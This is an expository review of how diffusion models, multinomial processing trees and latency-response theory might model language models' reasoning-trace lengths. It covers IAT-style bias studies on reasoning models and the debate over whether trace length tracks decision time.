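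The Quad model has no parameter for caution. Conrey and colleagues expect D to rise with attention and motivation, so greater caution and better evidence could both raise D. A diffusion model separates caution from the quality of evidence, but it combines the activation of an association with the failure to overcome it, because both weaken the evidence for the right answer. The choice of model therefore depends partly on which causes a researcher wants to separate.

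### Recoding as a rival explanation

The compatible block may be easy mainly because people simplify the task, rather than because of their associations. When flowers and pleasant words share a key, people can treat everything on that key as "good" and stop keeping track of four categories. Meissner and Rothermund (2013) included this simplification, called recoding, in a rival tree, the ReAL model. Its three processes are recoding (Re), evaluative associations (A) and identification of the right response from the category label (L). On a compatible trial without recoding, a person answers correctly with probability L + (1 − L)A, because either identification succeeds, or it fails and the association supplies the answer.

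*The Insect-Nonword IAT Revisited* used the ReAL model to reanalyze an experiment in which people apparently felt more positive about insects than about meaningless strings of letters. The reanalysis attributed this odd result to recoding and found that insects still activated negative associations. A tree without a recoding step could have attributed the whole effect to associations.

To estimate recoding, the equations in Meissner and Rothermund's supplement to *Estimating the Contributions of Associations and Recoding in the Implicit Association Test* separate trials that repeat the previous kind of judgement from trials that switch to another kind. This is hard to reproduce with a language model if every word comes in a fresh prompt, because there is no previous trial. The early evidence for the ReAL model was also narrow. According to Calanchini, Meissner and Klauer, in *The role of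 recoding in implicit social cognition*, researchers had validated it only on a modified IAT before they set out to test a shorter version.

### Adding response times to a tree

Basic trees ignore how long a response takes. *A Tutorial on Response-Time Extended Multinomial Processing Tree Models in Social Cognition* (Wilson, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) explains two ways to include it. Heck and Erdfelder's method (2016) sorts each person's responses into bins, such as fast and slow. A correct answer then becomes either "correct and fast" or "correct and slow", and each path through the tree gets a probability of ending in a fast response. This method doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of response times, but if the answers alone don't determine a tree's parameters, adding response times this way usually won't either.

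Klauer and Kellen's 2018 method gives each step its own average duration and adds up the durations along each path. It uses the whole distribution of times, so it can often estimate parameters that error rates alone can't determine. But it assumes that steps happen one after another and that their durations follow a particular distribution. A later version lets each step's duration follow a diffusion process, which would combine the two families of models.

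A simplified example shows how trace lengths could distinguish between the stronger and weaker associations. Suppose that resolving a conflict between an association and a detected answer takes a fixed number of tokens, regardless of the outcome, and that the rest of the trace is always the same length. Conflicts happen on AC × D of incompatible trials, which is 24 percent with the stronger association and 16.5 percent with the weaker one. If incompatible traces average 48 tokens more than compatible ones, resolving each conflict must take 200 tokens with the stronger association and 291 with the weaker one.

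We can tell which is true by comparing right and wrong answers, but not from the average alone. With the stronger association, conflicts occur in 21 percent of right answers and 36 percent of wrong ones, so wrong answers average 29 more tokens. With the weaker association, the figures are 9 and 48 percent, and wrong answers average 115 more tokens.

The results were less tidy when Wilson and colleagues applied both methods to real data, using the Quad model and race IATs from 138 students. Klauer and Kellen's method gave estimates of 188 milliseconds for successfully detecting the right answer and 47 milliseconds for overcoming an association. The second estimate is suspiciously short for a controlled process, but Wilson and colleagues point out that the two steps may overlap, which would make it too low. The two methods also gave different results for which paths through the tree were fastest.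 Wilson and colleagues present these results as a demonstration and ask readers not to draw conclusions from them.

The assumption of separate steps may suit reasoning traces better than human thought, because a model generates its tokens in order. If it works out the right category and then deals with a conflicting association, the two passages don't overlap in the trace. But the computation behind each token could handle both at once, and the model might overcome an association without writing anything about it.

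### What diffusion models found in the human test

The review *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* lists several processes other than associations that researchers using formal models have found in indirect measures such as the IAT. One is the trade-off between speed and accuracy, which depends on how cautious the participant is.

The largest analysis of this kind, Röhner and Lai's (2021) *A Diffusion Model Approach for Understanding the Impact of 17 Interventions*, applied EZ-diffusion to race IATs from six studies with 23,342 participants. In the control groups, the drift rate was 0.84 to 1.07 standard deviations lower on incompatible trials than on compatible ones. Boundary separation was 0.28 to 0.58 standard deviations higher, and non-decision time was 0.10 to 0.40 higher. People therefore took longer on incompatible trials for at least three reasons, with the largest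 difference in the strength of the evidence, which drift rate measures.

Eight of the 17 interventions reduced the usual IAT score, as did instructions on how to fake the test. In one of the most effective interventions, participants read a vivid story in which a White man attacks them and a Black man rescues them. All eight interventions and the faking instructions narrowed the differences in both drift rate and caution. The faking instructions had the biggest effect on caution, at 0.52 standard deviations. Almost all the effects disappeared within days.

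A lower IAT score after an intervention is therefore hard to interpret as a change in associations alone. Röhner and Lai suggest that the change in caution may be a by-product of the interventions making the two kinds of trial more equal in difficulty, since people become more cautious when a task is harder. Their data can't show whether this is right. Each person gave at most 60 responses per kind of trial, which is too few for precise individual estimates, although averages over thousands of people are more trustworthy.

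In a conference poster, *Dissociating Effects of Automatic from Controlled Processing*, LaFollette and Rubez (2023) report from diffusion models that caution confounds scores more strongly on socially sensitive IATs than on others. A reasoning model trained to handle race and gender carefully might show a similar pattern.

### The association test for reasoning models

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapted the IAT by replacing response times with trace lengths. Each prompt listed the words in every category, stated a rule and asked the model to sort one word. For example, the compatible rule for gender was always to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, and the incompatible rule was the reverse. The model had to choose "career" or "family" for a name such as Steve. The ten tests each used 20 versions of the prompt, for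 a total of 12,920 prompts per model.

The table gives average tokens on five of the tests, first under the compatible rule and then under the incompatible one. It leaves out refusals, as Lee and Lai's main analysis does.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 64, 126 | 196, 259 | 232, 253 | 106, 194 | 238, 441 |
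| White and Black names (first set), pleasant or unpleasant | 330, 522 | 222, 230 | 386, 339 | 140, 149 | 295, 317 |
| Men and women, career or family | 70, 99 | 177, 209 | 280, 213 | 94, 108 | 175, 181 |
| Mental and physical illness, temporary or permanent | 94, 94 | 216, 209 | 194, 185 | 124, 128 | 305, 352 |
| Young and old people, pleasant or unpleasant | 88, 131 | 213, 238 | 207, 219 | 113, 121 | 246, 270 |

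OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 53 percent more on average under the incompatible rule, and significantly more on nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b each wrote significantly more on eight. Qwen3-8B also usually wrote more, though its 23-token difference on the test about young and old people is smaller than the standard error of 27. The counts for o3-mini are rough because OpenAI's interface reported them only in multiples of 64.

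Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the usual pattern for flowers, musical instruments and age. On the other seven tests, including all those on race and gender, it wrote more under the compatible rule. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely reason. Its traces discussed bias far more than those of the other models, and 16 percent of Claude's traces mentioned the IAT by name. Deliberate correction after recognising the test does not easily explain the reversal, although people who fake the IAT also slow down on compatible trials. Claude mentioned the test nearly three times as often under the incompatible rule, where its traces were usually shorter.

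Refusals further complicate the comparison. Claude refused 21 percent of prompts, gpt-oss-20b 19 percent and o3-mini 6 percent, nearly always on the race tests. Most of o3-mini's refusals came under the incompatible rule, and most of Claude's under the compatible one. Refusals were also longer than other responses, and including them increased o3-mini's measured racial bias. A tree could treat refusal as a third answer with its own branch, whereas the standard diffusion model has only two boundaries.

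### Weaker evidence, caution or overcoming

Lee and Lai interpret longer traces as greater computational effort, but this effort could have several causes. When the model classifies the word "rose" under the rule that flowers are unpleasant, its association between roses and pleasantness could count as evidence against the right answer, which lowers the drift rate and lengthens the trace. The rule could also make the model more cautious, so that it rereads the instructions even though its evidence is just as good. Or the model could quickly find the right answer, detect that it conflicts with the association, and use extra tokens to overcome that association. It might also simply use more words to restate an unusual rule.

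The spread of lengths is weak evidence against the idea that the incompatible rule adds a fixed amount of wording. For flowers and insects, Qwen3-8B's standard deviation rose from 71 to 185 tokens under that rule, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 63 to 105. However, these figures pool many words and prompts, and the rule may have added more tokens for some flowers than for others.

Lee and Lai do not report error rates, so nobody can fit the Quad model to their published tables. Errors may be rare, because the prompt gives the rule explicitly. The flower test has 1,000 prompts per rule, so an error rate of 1 percent would yield only ten errors per rule. However, Lee and Lai have published the traces of the four models other than o3-mini, and researchers could search these for mistakes and for passages that mention a conflict.

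*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) provides related evidence by comparing answers with and without reasoning. Apsel and Jones asked models to match words with social groups on 15 stereotypes and scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 means entirely stereotyped. Turning on reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not. The scores of Gemini and Llama models barely changed. Reasoning produced no similar reduction for words without social content, such as "cause", which tends to appear near negative words.

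The results for Claude and the OpenAI models would make sense if reasoning let a model overcome social associations that remained active, or if it stopped the associations from becoming active. The Quad model distinguishes these possibilities in principle, but it needs a task with right and wrong answers, and Apsel and Jones's matching task has none.

In searches repeated in December 2026, a researcher found no published study that fits a multinomial processing tree to a language model's answers or reasoning traces. The closest match, *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), fits trees to people's memories of which ideas they had produced with AI and which without it.

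An experiment could keep Lee and Lai's prompts and add a condition whose rule uses arbitrary labels, such as "flowers belong to category X and insects to category Y". The model would still have to apply a rule, but no association would favour either label. Accuracy in this condition would give D, provided the rules are equally easy to apply, and the compatible and incompatible conditions would then give AC and OB. To produce enough errors, the experimenter could use a weaker model or place the rule in a long list of others. Swapping the labels would show whether the model is biased towards one of them.

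Trace lengths from the same prompts could then help separate caution from overcoming. If the model overcomes an association only when one becomes active, many incompatible traces should look like those for arbitrary labels, while the rest contain an extra passage. Higher caution should instead shift the whole distribution of lengths and stretch its tail. This difference would disappear if nearly every flower activated an association, because nearly every incompatible trace would contain the extra passage. The experimenter would therefore want to include some words with only weak associations and sample each word a few hundred times under each rule.

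## The case for measuring length without a process model

Most benchmark data has only one answer per model and question. That is too few to fit a diffusion model or a processing tree, but enough for a method from psychometrics, the statistics of testing, that estimates each test-taker's ability and speed without describing how they reach their answers. For language models, trace length takes the place of time. A model whose traces tend to be short for the questions it answers has a high *latent speed*.

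### Ability and speed in human tests

Computerised exams record how long each person spends on each question. This time depends on both how much work the question takes and how fast the person works. Someone who spends 90 seconds on a long algebra problem may be working faster than someone who spends 60 seconds on a short one.

*A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2005) provides the standard way to separate the person's effect on response time from the question's. It models the expected logarithm of the time as the question's time intensity minus the person's speed. A separate equation predicts accuracy from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. A second level of the model describes how ability and speed are related across people, and how difficulty and time intensity are related across questions.

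The framework assumes that each person works at a constant speed throughout the test. It also assumes that once we know someone's ability and speed, the time they spend on a question doesn't help predict whether they got it right. Van der Linden admits that the second assumption "may seem daring", since the same person produces both the answer and the time. He argues that if both equations fit, ability and speed already capture everything about the person that affects the answer or the time.

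Without the second level, correlations between scores and times can mislead. One study used an adaptive test, which gives harder questions to people who are doing well. Ability and speed were unrelated, but people with higher ability spent substantially longer on the test because they got harder questions, which tended to take more time (the correlation was 0.65). An analyst who looked only at total times would have wrongly concluded that people with higher ability work more slowly.

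### The equations for language models

*Latency-Response Theory Model*, by Zhiyu Xu and three other statisticians, adapts this framework to language models. Their version, LaRT, has three equations, in which i stands for an AI model and j for a question. R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and T is the trace length in tokens.

P(R_ij = 1) = Φ(a_j θ_i + b_j)

log T_ij ~ Normal(mean ω_j − φ_j τ_i, variance λ_j)

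(θ_i, τ_i) ~ Normal(means 0, variances 1, correlation ρ)

The first line is a probit model, which uses the function Φ to turn any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(−0.5) is 0.31. The AI model's ability is θ, the question's easiness is b, and the question's discrimination, a, measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with a = 1 and b = −0.5, an AI model of average ability (θ = 0) is right 31 percent of the time, and one a standard deviation above average is right 69 percent of the time.

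In the second line, ω is the average log length for the question, and τ is latent speed. The minus sign means that faster models write less. The question's φ determines how much latent speed affects length, and λ is the variation that remains. Suppose ω is 6.91, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and φ is 0.5. The median trace is then 1,000 tokens for a model of average speed, 607 for a model one standard deviation faster, and 1,649 for a model one standard deviation slower.

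The third line links ability and latent speed through ρ. If ρ is −0.8, a model one standard deviation above average in ability has an expected latent speed of −0.8. At that speed, its median trace on the same question would be about 1,490 tokens.

The log-normal distribution in the second line allows only positive lengths and has a long right tail. Van der Linden chose it for human response times mainly because its shape fits, and he expected that researchers who knew more about the underlying process might replace it. Xu and colleagues add that traces usually have hundreds or thousands of tokens, and that the log-normal approximates common counting distributions when counts are that large. The log-normal also simplifies the mathematics. When Xu and colleagues simulated data from a different length distribution and a different accuracy curve, LaRT still ranked the simulated models well.

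None of these reasons concerns how a model decides to stop reasoning. Decision times in a diffusion model also have a long right tail, so a good log-normal fit would not be evidence against the diffusion model.

Because LaRT works with the logarithm of trace length, anything that makes all of a model's traces 50 percent longer adds 0.41 to every log length, and LaRT attributes most or all of that increase to latent speed. Latent speed therefore partly reflects how a model splits text into tokens. Xu and colleagues counted each model's tokens with its own tokenizer, so a model that splits words into smaller pieces would seem slower even if it wrote the same text.

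### What the data showed

Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open-weight models, from the small, old GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, on MATH-500 and three smaller sets of competition maths problems, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. To get more data, they ran the models with two prompts, one with a worked example and one without, and treated each pairing of model and prompt as a separate subject. After they removed the pairings that got nothing right, 138 remained. They capped traces at 10,240 tokens and applied a mild repetition penalty, because some models otherwise repeated the same text until they reached the cap.

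The estimated correlation between ability and latent speed was strongly negative on all four sets, and stronger on the harder ones, meaning that more capable models tended to write longer traces. The researchers call this "highly intuitive", but the correlation does not show that longer reasoning makes a model more capable. Their sample mixes models trained to reason at length, such as QwQ-32B, with older ones such as Llama 2 that had no such training. Newer training methods may have raised both accuracy and length.

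Trace lengths improved predictions. The researchers combined the three competition sets into 100 questions, estimated the question parameters from 100 test-takers, and tested the predictions on 28 others. They estimated each test-taker's ability from 80 questions and predicted whether it would answer the other 20 correctly, repeating this until they had covered all 100. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 or 0) was 0.183 with LaRT and 0.269 with a model that used only accuracy. LaRT also needed fewer questions to estimate ability and fewer AI models to estimate the question parameters, and it gave more consistent results across the four sets.

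We can work out roughly how much the lengths are worth. The precision of an ability estimate, which is one divided by its variance, is approximately

1 / (1 − ρ²) + the information from each question's answer

The first term is 1 if ρ is 0 and 2.78 if ρ is −0.8, the value Xu and colleagues used in most of their simulations. A single answer to a question with a discrimination of 0.75 adds at most 0.36, so the lengths add about as much as five more answers. That helps a lot on a test of 20 questions and very little on a test of 200. LaRT's advantage in simulations also shrank as the test got longer. Lengths also help on questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong, where the answers alone reveal little.

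Using length to estimate ability can produce odd rankings. On AIME25, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answered 15 questions correctly with an average of 5,168 tokens, while its Instruct version answered 14 correctly with 5,922. The Thinking version ranked higher under the accuracy-only model but lower under LaRT. Xu and colleagues attribute the LaRT ranking to the Instruct version using more computation. Most users would prefer the version that got more answers right with fewer tokens.

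The ranking makes more sense as a prediction. Among these models, long traces usually go with high ability, so LaRT raises its estimate for a model that writes more. It would also raise its estimate for a model that became wordier without becoming more able. The effect has limits, since Qwen3-32B, which also got 14 right and used 8,333 tokens, ranked below the other two under both methods.

### What the identifiability theorem proves

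If two different sets of parameters predicted exactly the same data, an analyst couldn't tell which was right, however much data they collected. Xu and colleagues prove that this can't happen in LaRT if at least three questions have a non-zero a, at least three have a non-zero φ, and the a values and the φ values each sum to more than zero.

A small example shows why three questions are enough. In LaRT, the covariance between the log lengths on two questions, taken across AI models, is the product of their φ values. If the covariance for questions 1 and 2 is 0.06, their φ values could be 0.2 and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, or many other pairs. If a third question has a covariance of 0.08 with question 1 and 0.12 with question 2, then multiplying 0.06 by 0.08 and dividing by 0.12 gives the square of question 1's φ, 0.04. The three φ values must therefore be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, or the same numbers with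 minus signs, which the condition on the sums rules out. Each question's λ is then the variance that φ does not explain. Similar reasoning applies to a, and ρ comes from how accuracy on one question varies with length on another.

The proof assumes the form of the model, including a single ability and a single latent speed for each AI model. It guarantees that the data can determine the model's parameters, but not that latent speed has only one cause. Suppose an analyst replaced −τ with the sum of two traits, caution and wordiness. Adding 0.1 to every AI model's caution and subtracting 0.1 from its wordiness would leave all the predicted lengths unchanged, so the lengths could determine only the sum. LaRT avoids this problem by not splitting −τ into separate traits. Accuracy data could help separate them, but only if the analyst assumed something about how caution affects accuracy. Process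 models make such assumptions, but they have identifiability problems of their own.

### Two models with the same latent speed

In a hypothetical test, every question has a = 1, b = 0, φ = 0.5 and ω = 6.68, the logarithm of 800. Two AI models take the test, and both write 800 tokens to reach a first answer. On half of its runs, the cautious model then writes another 1,000 tokens rechecking its work, which corrects some errors. The wordy model always writes another 400 tokens restating its solution.

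| | Cautious model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 800 or 1,800, equally often | Always 1,200 |
| Average log length | 7.09 | 7.09 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Ability in LaRT (θ) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Latent speed in LaRT (τ) | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Accuracy without the extra text | 70% | 80% |

LaRT gives both models the same ability and latent speed. But if a developer stopped both at their first answer, the cautious one would lose ten points of accuracy and the wordy one would lose none. A third model could have the same scores because its weak evidence leads it to write 400 tokens of failed attempts before it finds an approach that works.

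*OckBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures accuracy and token use together, found that models with similar accuracy on the same problem can differ up to fivefold in the number of tokens they use. Latent speed would measure this difference but would not explain it.

The cautious model's lengths vary from run to run, while the wordy model's do not. A diffusion model would use this difference, but LaRT can't, because it has one λ per question, shared by all AI models. Researchers could extend LaRT by sampling each question several times and giving each AI model its own variance. This would distinguish the two models in the table, but occasional wordiness could still be mistaken for caution, as it can in EZ-diffusion.

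Xu and colleagues considered diffusion and race models but rejected them because they wanted an "assumption-light" method of measurement, and these models make specific assumptions about the reasoning process. This is a sensible choice for comparing AI models on a benchmark, where the aim is to predict which questions a model will get right and a wrong theory of reasoning could make the predictions worse. Such a method is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether shorter traces would reduce accuracy.

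### From many models to one

The finding that more capable models write longer traces is about differences between models, so it does not imply that any one model is more accurate when it writes more. Van der Linden points out that more able people may work faster than others, even though each of them would make more mistakes by speeding up.

Language models could show the opposite pattern, with length and accuracy correlated positively across models but negatively within each one. For example, three models might average 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens on the same questions and get 50, 65 and 80 percent right. Each model could still be ten points less accurate on the longer half of its traces for any given question, perhaps because it writes more when it is stuck.

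LaRT cannot detect this pattern because it assumes that, once a model's ability, its latent speed and the question are fixed, right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths. This assumption often fails in human tests, for example because people change speed or strategy between questions. Xu and colleagues expect that it may fail for language models too, since some write long but mistaken traces on hard problems. They suggest a future version with separate length distributions for right and wrong answers.

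Latent speed may not be constant within a model. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's latent speed fell sharply as the problem sets got harder, meaning that, compared with the other models, it wrote little on easy problems and a lot on hard ones. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (2024) describes Fox and Marianti's extension of the human framework, which lets a person's speed change during a test. A language model that gets every question in a fresh prompt can't tire or run short of time, so it would make more sense to let its latent speed depend on the question's difficulty.

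LaRT could still help researchers choose what to study with a process model. They could use existing benchmark data to find two AI models with about the same ability and latent speed, then sample each a few hundred times on a few questions that they sometimes get wrong. If one model's trace lengths varied much more than the other's, or if its accuracy fell further when researchers stopped it early, the two would probably be writing long traces for different reasons.

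## The case that trace length does not time a decision

Diffusion models, trees extended with response times, and LaRT all use trace length in place of response time. The best-known evidence for this comes from Andrea de Varda and colleagues, who gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models. The problems that took people longest also produced the longest traces. Critics accept the correlation but deny that it shows what trace length measures. If they are right, a diffusion model fitted to trace lengths would be modeling something other than decision time.

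### The correlation with human response times

The preprint of *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports a correlation between trace length and human response time in four domains of reasoning. The version PNAS published in 2025 covers seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, summarise the debate that followed and give the main figures, which are for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across tasks.

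The first figure comes from comparing problems of one kind, such as one sum with another, and the second from comparing the averages for each kind. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation in response time that a straight-line fit to trace length accounts for, which is about 32 percent within a task and 94 percent across tasks. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. The most of both went to the ARC challenge, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers counted tokens instead of seconds for the models because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on the problem.

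The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven averages, from very different tasks. Any quantity that is small for arithmetic and large for grid puzzles would correlate well with response time, including the amount of material the solver has to take in. The 0.57 correlation is better evidence because it comes from problems of the same kind, which are more alike.

A diffusion model has to explain variation between runs on the same question, and neither figure measures that. A sum with three numbers may take people longer than a sum with two, and lead a model to write a longer trace, simply because it has more steps. Averages can also rise together while the processes behind them differ. For example, Wang found that models write more on the problems they get wrong, while people spend less time on the ones they get wrong.

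### Shorter traces with the same accuracy

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that a correlation can't show that human and LLM reasoning are alike. They varied trace length directly by running gpt-oss-120b on six of the seven tasks at low, medium and high effort, and with the trace removed. If the model needed its trace to reach a decision, shortening the trace should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks.

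A supporter of process models could answer that caution has little effect on accuracy when questions are easy. With a drift rate of 4, cutting the boundary separation from 2 to 1 halves the average decision time but lowers accuracy only from 99.97 to 98.2 percent. Hu and Wang also found that the effort setting barely changes the length of this model's arithmetic traces, so comparing low and high effort reveals little about those tasks.

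The condition with no trace is harder to reconcile with the view that trace length measures decision time. In a diffusion model, a decision made in no time uses no evidence, so the answer to a two-choice question would be a guess. If a language model answers about as well without a trace, it either worked through the problem in the visible answer or decided without writing out any reasoning. Either way, the length of its usual trace is a poor measure of how long the decision takes.

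Vankov and colleagues also compared people and gpt-oss-120b on 12 simple arithmetic problems. People took longer over two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, but the model wrote about the same amount for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have learned from training examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and now reproduce that pattern without doing more computation. Such a model would write a long trace for any question that looked hard, even one it could answer easily. But copying can't account for every long trace, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write them by being rewarded for correct answers, with no example solutions to copy.

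De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and capture key dimensions of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang, drawing on that reply, attribute the long traces for trivial sums to a floor, a minimum number of tokens that every trace contains. Suppose a model needs 60 tokens to restate any sum and give the result, 2 tokens to add single-digit numbers, and 6 to add double-digit numbers. Its traces would have 62 and 66 tokens, nearly the same length, even though the adding took three times as many tokens in the second. This explanation is plausible, but it assigns nearly all of a short trace to the non-decision component.

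Hu and Wang tested this on two gpt-oss models with 168 arithmetic problems, half written in digits and half in words. They compared addition with subtraction, problems without carrying with problems that require it, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. That count overstates the evidence because it repeats the same 16 comparisons at three effort settings, which produced nearly identical arithmetic traces. Still, even 15 out of 16 would be unlikely by chance.

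The difference between problems with two numbers and problems with three was the most reliable, but a third number also gives a model more to copy out. Carrying is a better test, because 27 + 35 requires a carry but is no longer to write than 23 + 35. On problems written in digits, people took significantly longer when they had to carry, and gpt-oss-120b wrote significantly more. The smaller model did not show this effect. On problems written in words, carrying made no significant difference for people or for the two models taken together.

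Trace length therefore reflects, to some extent, how much work a problem takes. But an extra step is not the same as slower accumulation of evidence. A model that writes out every carry in an arithmetic problem does so regardless of how cautious it is.

### Unfaithful text and different mechanisms

In a letter to PNAS, Yueqing Hu, first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, raised the possibility that a trace is scaffolding, meaning text that helps the model produce its next tokens but does not faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful to account for how much effort human thinking takes. People who think aloud don't describe their mental processes perfectly either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation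 probably isn't in language.

The reply is a good one as far as timing is concerned. If someone hums while working out a sum and stops on reaching the answer, the humming lasts as long as the thinking, although a listener could learn nothing about the thinking from the tune. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites research in which meaningless filler tokens could replace a chain of thought on some tasks. This suggests that the extra computation sometimes matters more than the words.

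Trace length is a good measure of how long a decision takes only if the model uses a consistent number of tokens for the same work and stops writing once it has decided. A model that uses 10 tokens on a division in one run and 40 on the same division in the next does not meet the first condition. If it also keeps writing after it has settled on an answer, its trace is too long by an unknown amount.

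In a letter, Dujmović objects more generally that similar behaviour does not show a similar mechanism. In his analogy, a bird and a car both take longer to cover a greater distance, but an engineer could not work out how an engine runs by studying wings. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match between trace length and human response time is worth explaining in its own right. Hu and Wang describe this defence as a claim at the rational level, which concerns what a problem requires of any efficient solver, rather than the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps a particular solver takes.

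That defence preserves the correlation but gives little support to process models. A diffusion model is a theory at the algorithmic level because it describes how evidence accumulates to a threshold. If people and language models both take longer over hard problems only because those problems require more of any solver, the correlation gives no reason to expect thresholds in a language model. Dujmović's objection is also limited, because a diffusion model could describe reasoning traces well even if people reasoned entirely differently. A good or bad match with people therefore can't show whether the model describes the traces, so researchers have to test it on the traces themselves.

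### Replications and a failure

The correlation has replicated fairly well on similar tasks. Hu and Wang found it in both gpt-oss models on all six tasks they tried, at every effort setting. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks and was about 0.89 across tasks, although they left out the ARC challenge, the most demanding task for both people and models in the original study.

Arthur looked for the correlation in abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for some observations. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they" later have to make something seem like part of the act. The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose this kind of problem because a model can't tell from the form of such a problem how hard it is. A model might have learned which forms of logical syllogism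 are difficult, and might write more for those without searching any harder.

The 120 participants took longer on longer items (a correlation of 0.67), as one would expect from reading time alone. Arthur therefore removed the effect of item length before comparing people with models. The remaining correlations for reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model prompted to write out its steps, had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not significantly higher, so the results don't show that training a model to reason strengthens the correlation.

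These figures came from one greedy output per item. Arthur then ran three models 10 or 25 times per item at the temperatures their developers recommend, and averaged the lengths. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-R1's smaller rise was not significant. The averaging, the higher temperature, or both could have caused the improvement. If averaging did, a single trace is a noisy measure of how much a model typically writes on an item. A process model would have to explain that noise, and we can't tell from correlations between averages whether it could.

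Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, report no consistent relation between how hard people found test items and how many reasoning tokens OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used on them. The items came from two experiments in which Italian speakers had matched real words with invented ones. In the first, for example, people chose whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism).

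This result is weaker evidence about timing than it might seem. People disagreed on most items, with average disagreement equivalent to a 71–29 split. In the first experiment, neither reasoning model matched people's choices significantly more often than chance. Chen and colleagues also ran every item three times, and the two models gave the same answer in all three runs on between 16 and 52 percent of items, depending on the model, experiment and prompt. Three coin tosses would all match 25 percent of the time. If the models were close to guessing, or used different cues from people, there is no reason for their traces to lengthen on the items people found hard. The failure does show that the correlation depends on people and models finding the same problems hard.

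### The effect of distillation

In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate the traces of a stronger "teacher". Hu and Wang describe an earlier study by Hu and others that compared teachers with their students. The teachers had learned by reinforcement learning, and their trace lengths had an average correlation of 0.64 with human costs. The students still wrote long traces, but their average correlation was only 0.34. Length therefore accounted for 12 percent of the variation for the students, compared with 41 percent for the teachers.

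This is evidence against the idea that models match human response times because they have copied examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, since the students copied such examples and the match got worse. But it also supports the critics' broader point that a model can learn to write at length without adjusting the length to the problem's difficulty.

A less damaging explanation is that a student model is usually weaker than its teacher and may struggle with different problems. Its trace lengths could then closely follow what it finds difficult while matching what people find difficult less well. Researchers could test this by comparing a student's trace lengths with its own error rates. Until someone does, it would be risky to assume that length means the same thing in a distilled model as in its teacher. This matters because Hu and Wang describe this kind of distillation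 as the main way developers produce efficient reasoning models.

### Where the model settles on an answer

A model's traces could be longer on average for harder problems and still continue long after each decision. Researchers therefore look for the commitment point, the place in a trace after which the answer the model would give no longer changes. They have to interrupt the trace to find out what that answer is.

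Zhai and colleagues forced models to answer early and found that 61 to 93 percent of the steps in correct traces came after the first right answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) instead cut finished traces at fixed percentages of their length, fed each partial trace back to a model, and used the model's next-token predictions to measure the probability of each answer option. It tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and the broader MMLU-Pro. Accuracy and commitment to an answer both kept rising as the models received more of the trace, mainly because of relevant content in the text.

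The first result suggests that most of a trace comes after the decision, and the second suggests that the decision continues until the trace ends. The results conflict partly because of how commitment is defined. Suppose an experimenter interrupts one trace at ten points. The trace addresses a yes-or-no question about the number 1,003, and the correct answer is "no".

| Share of trace written | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
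|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Probability of "no" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The same trace has 60 percent of its length left after commitment if commitment means the first right answer, 40 percent if it means the last change in the preferred answer, and 10 percent if it means a probability of at least 0.95.

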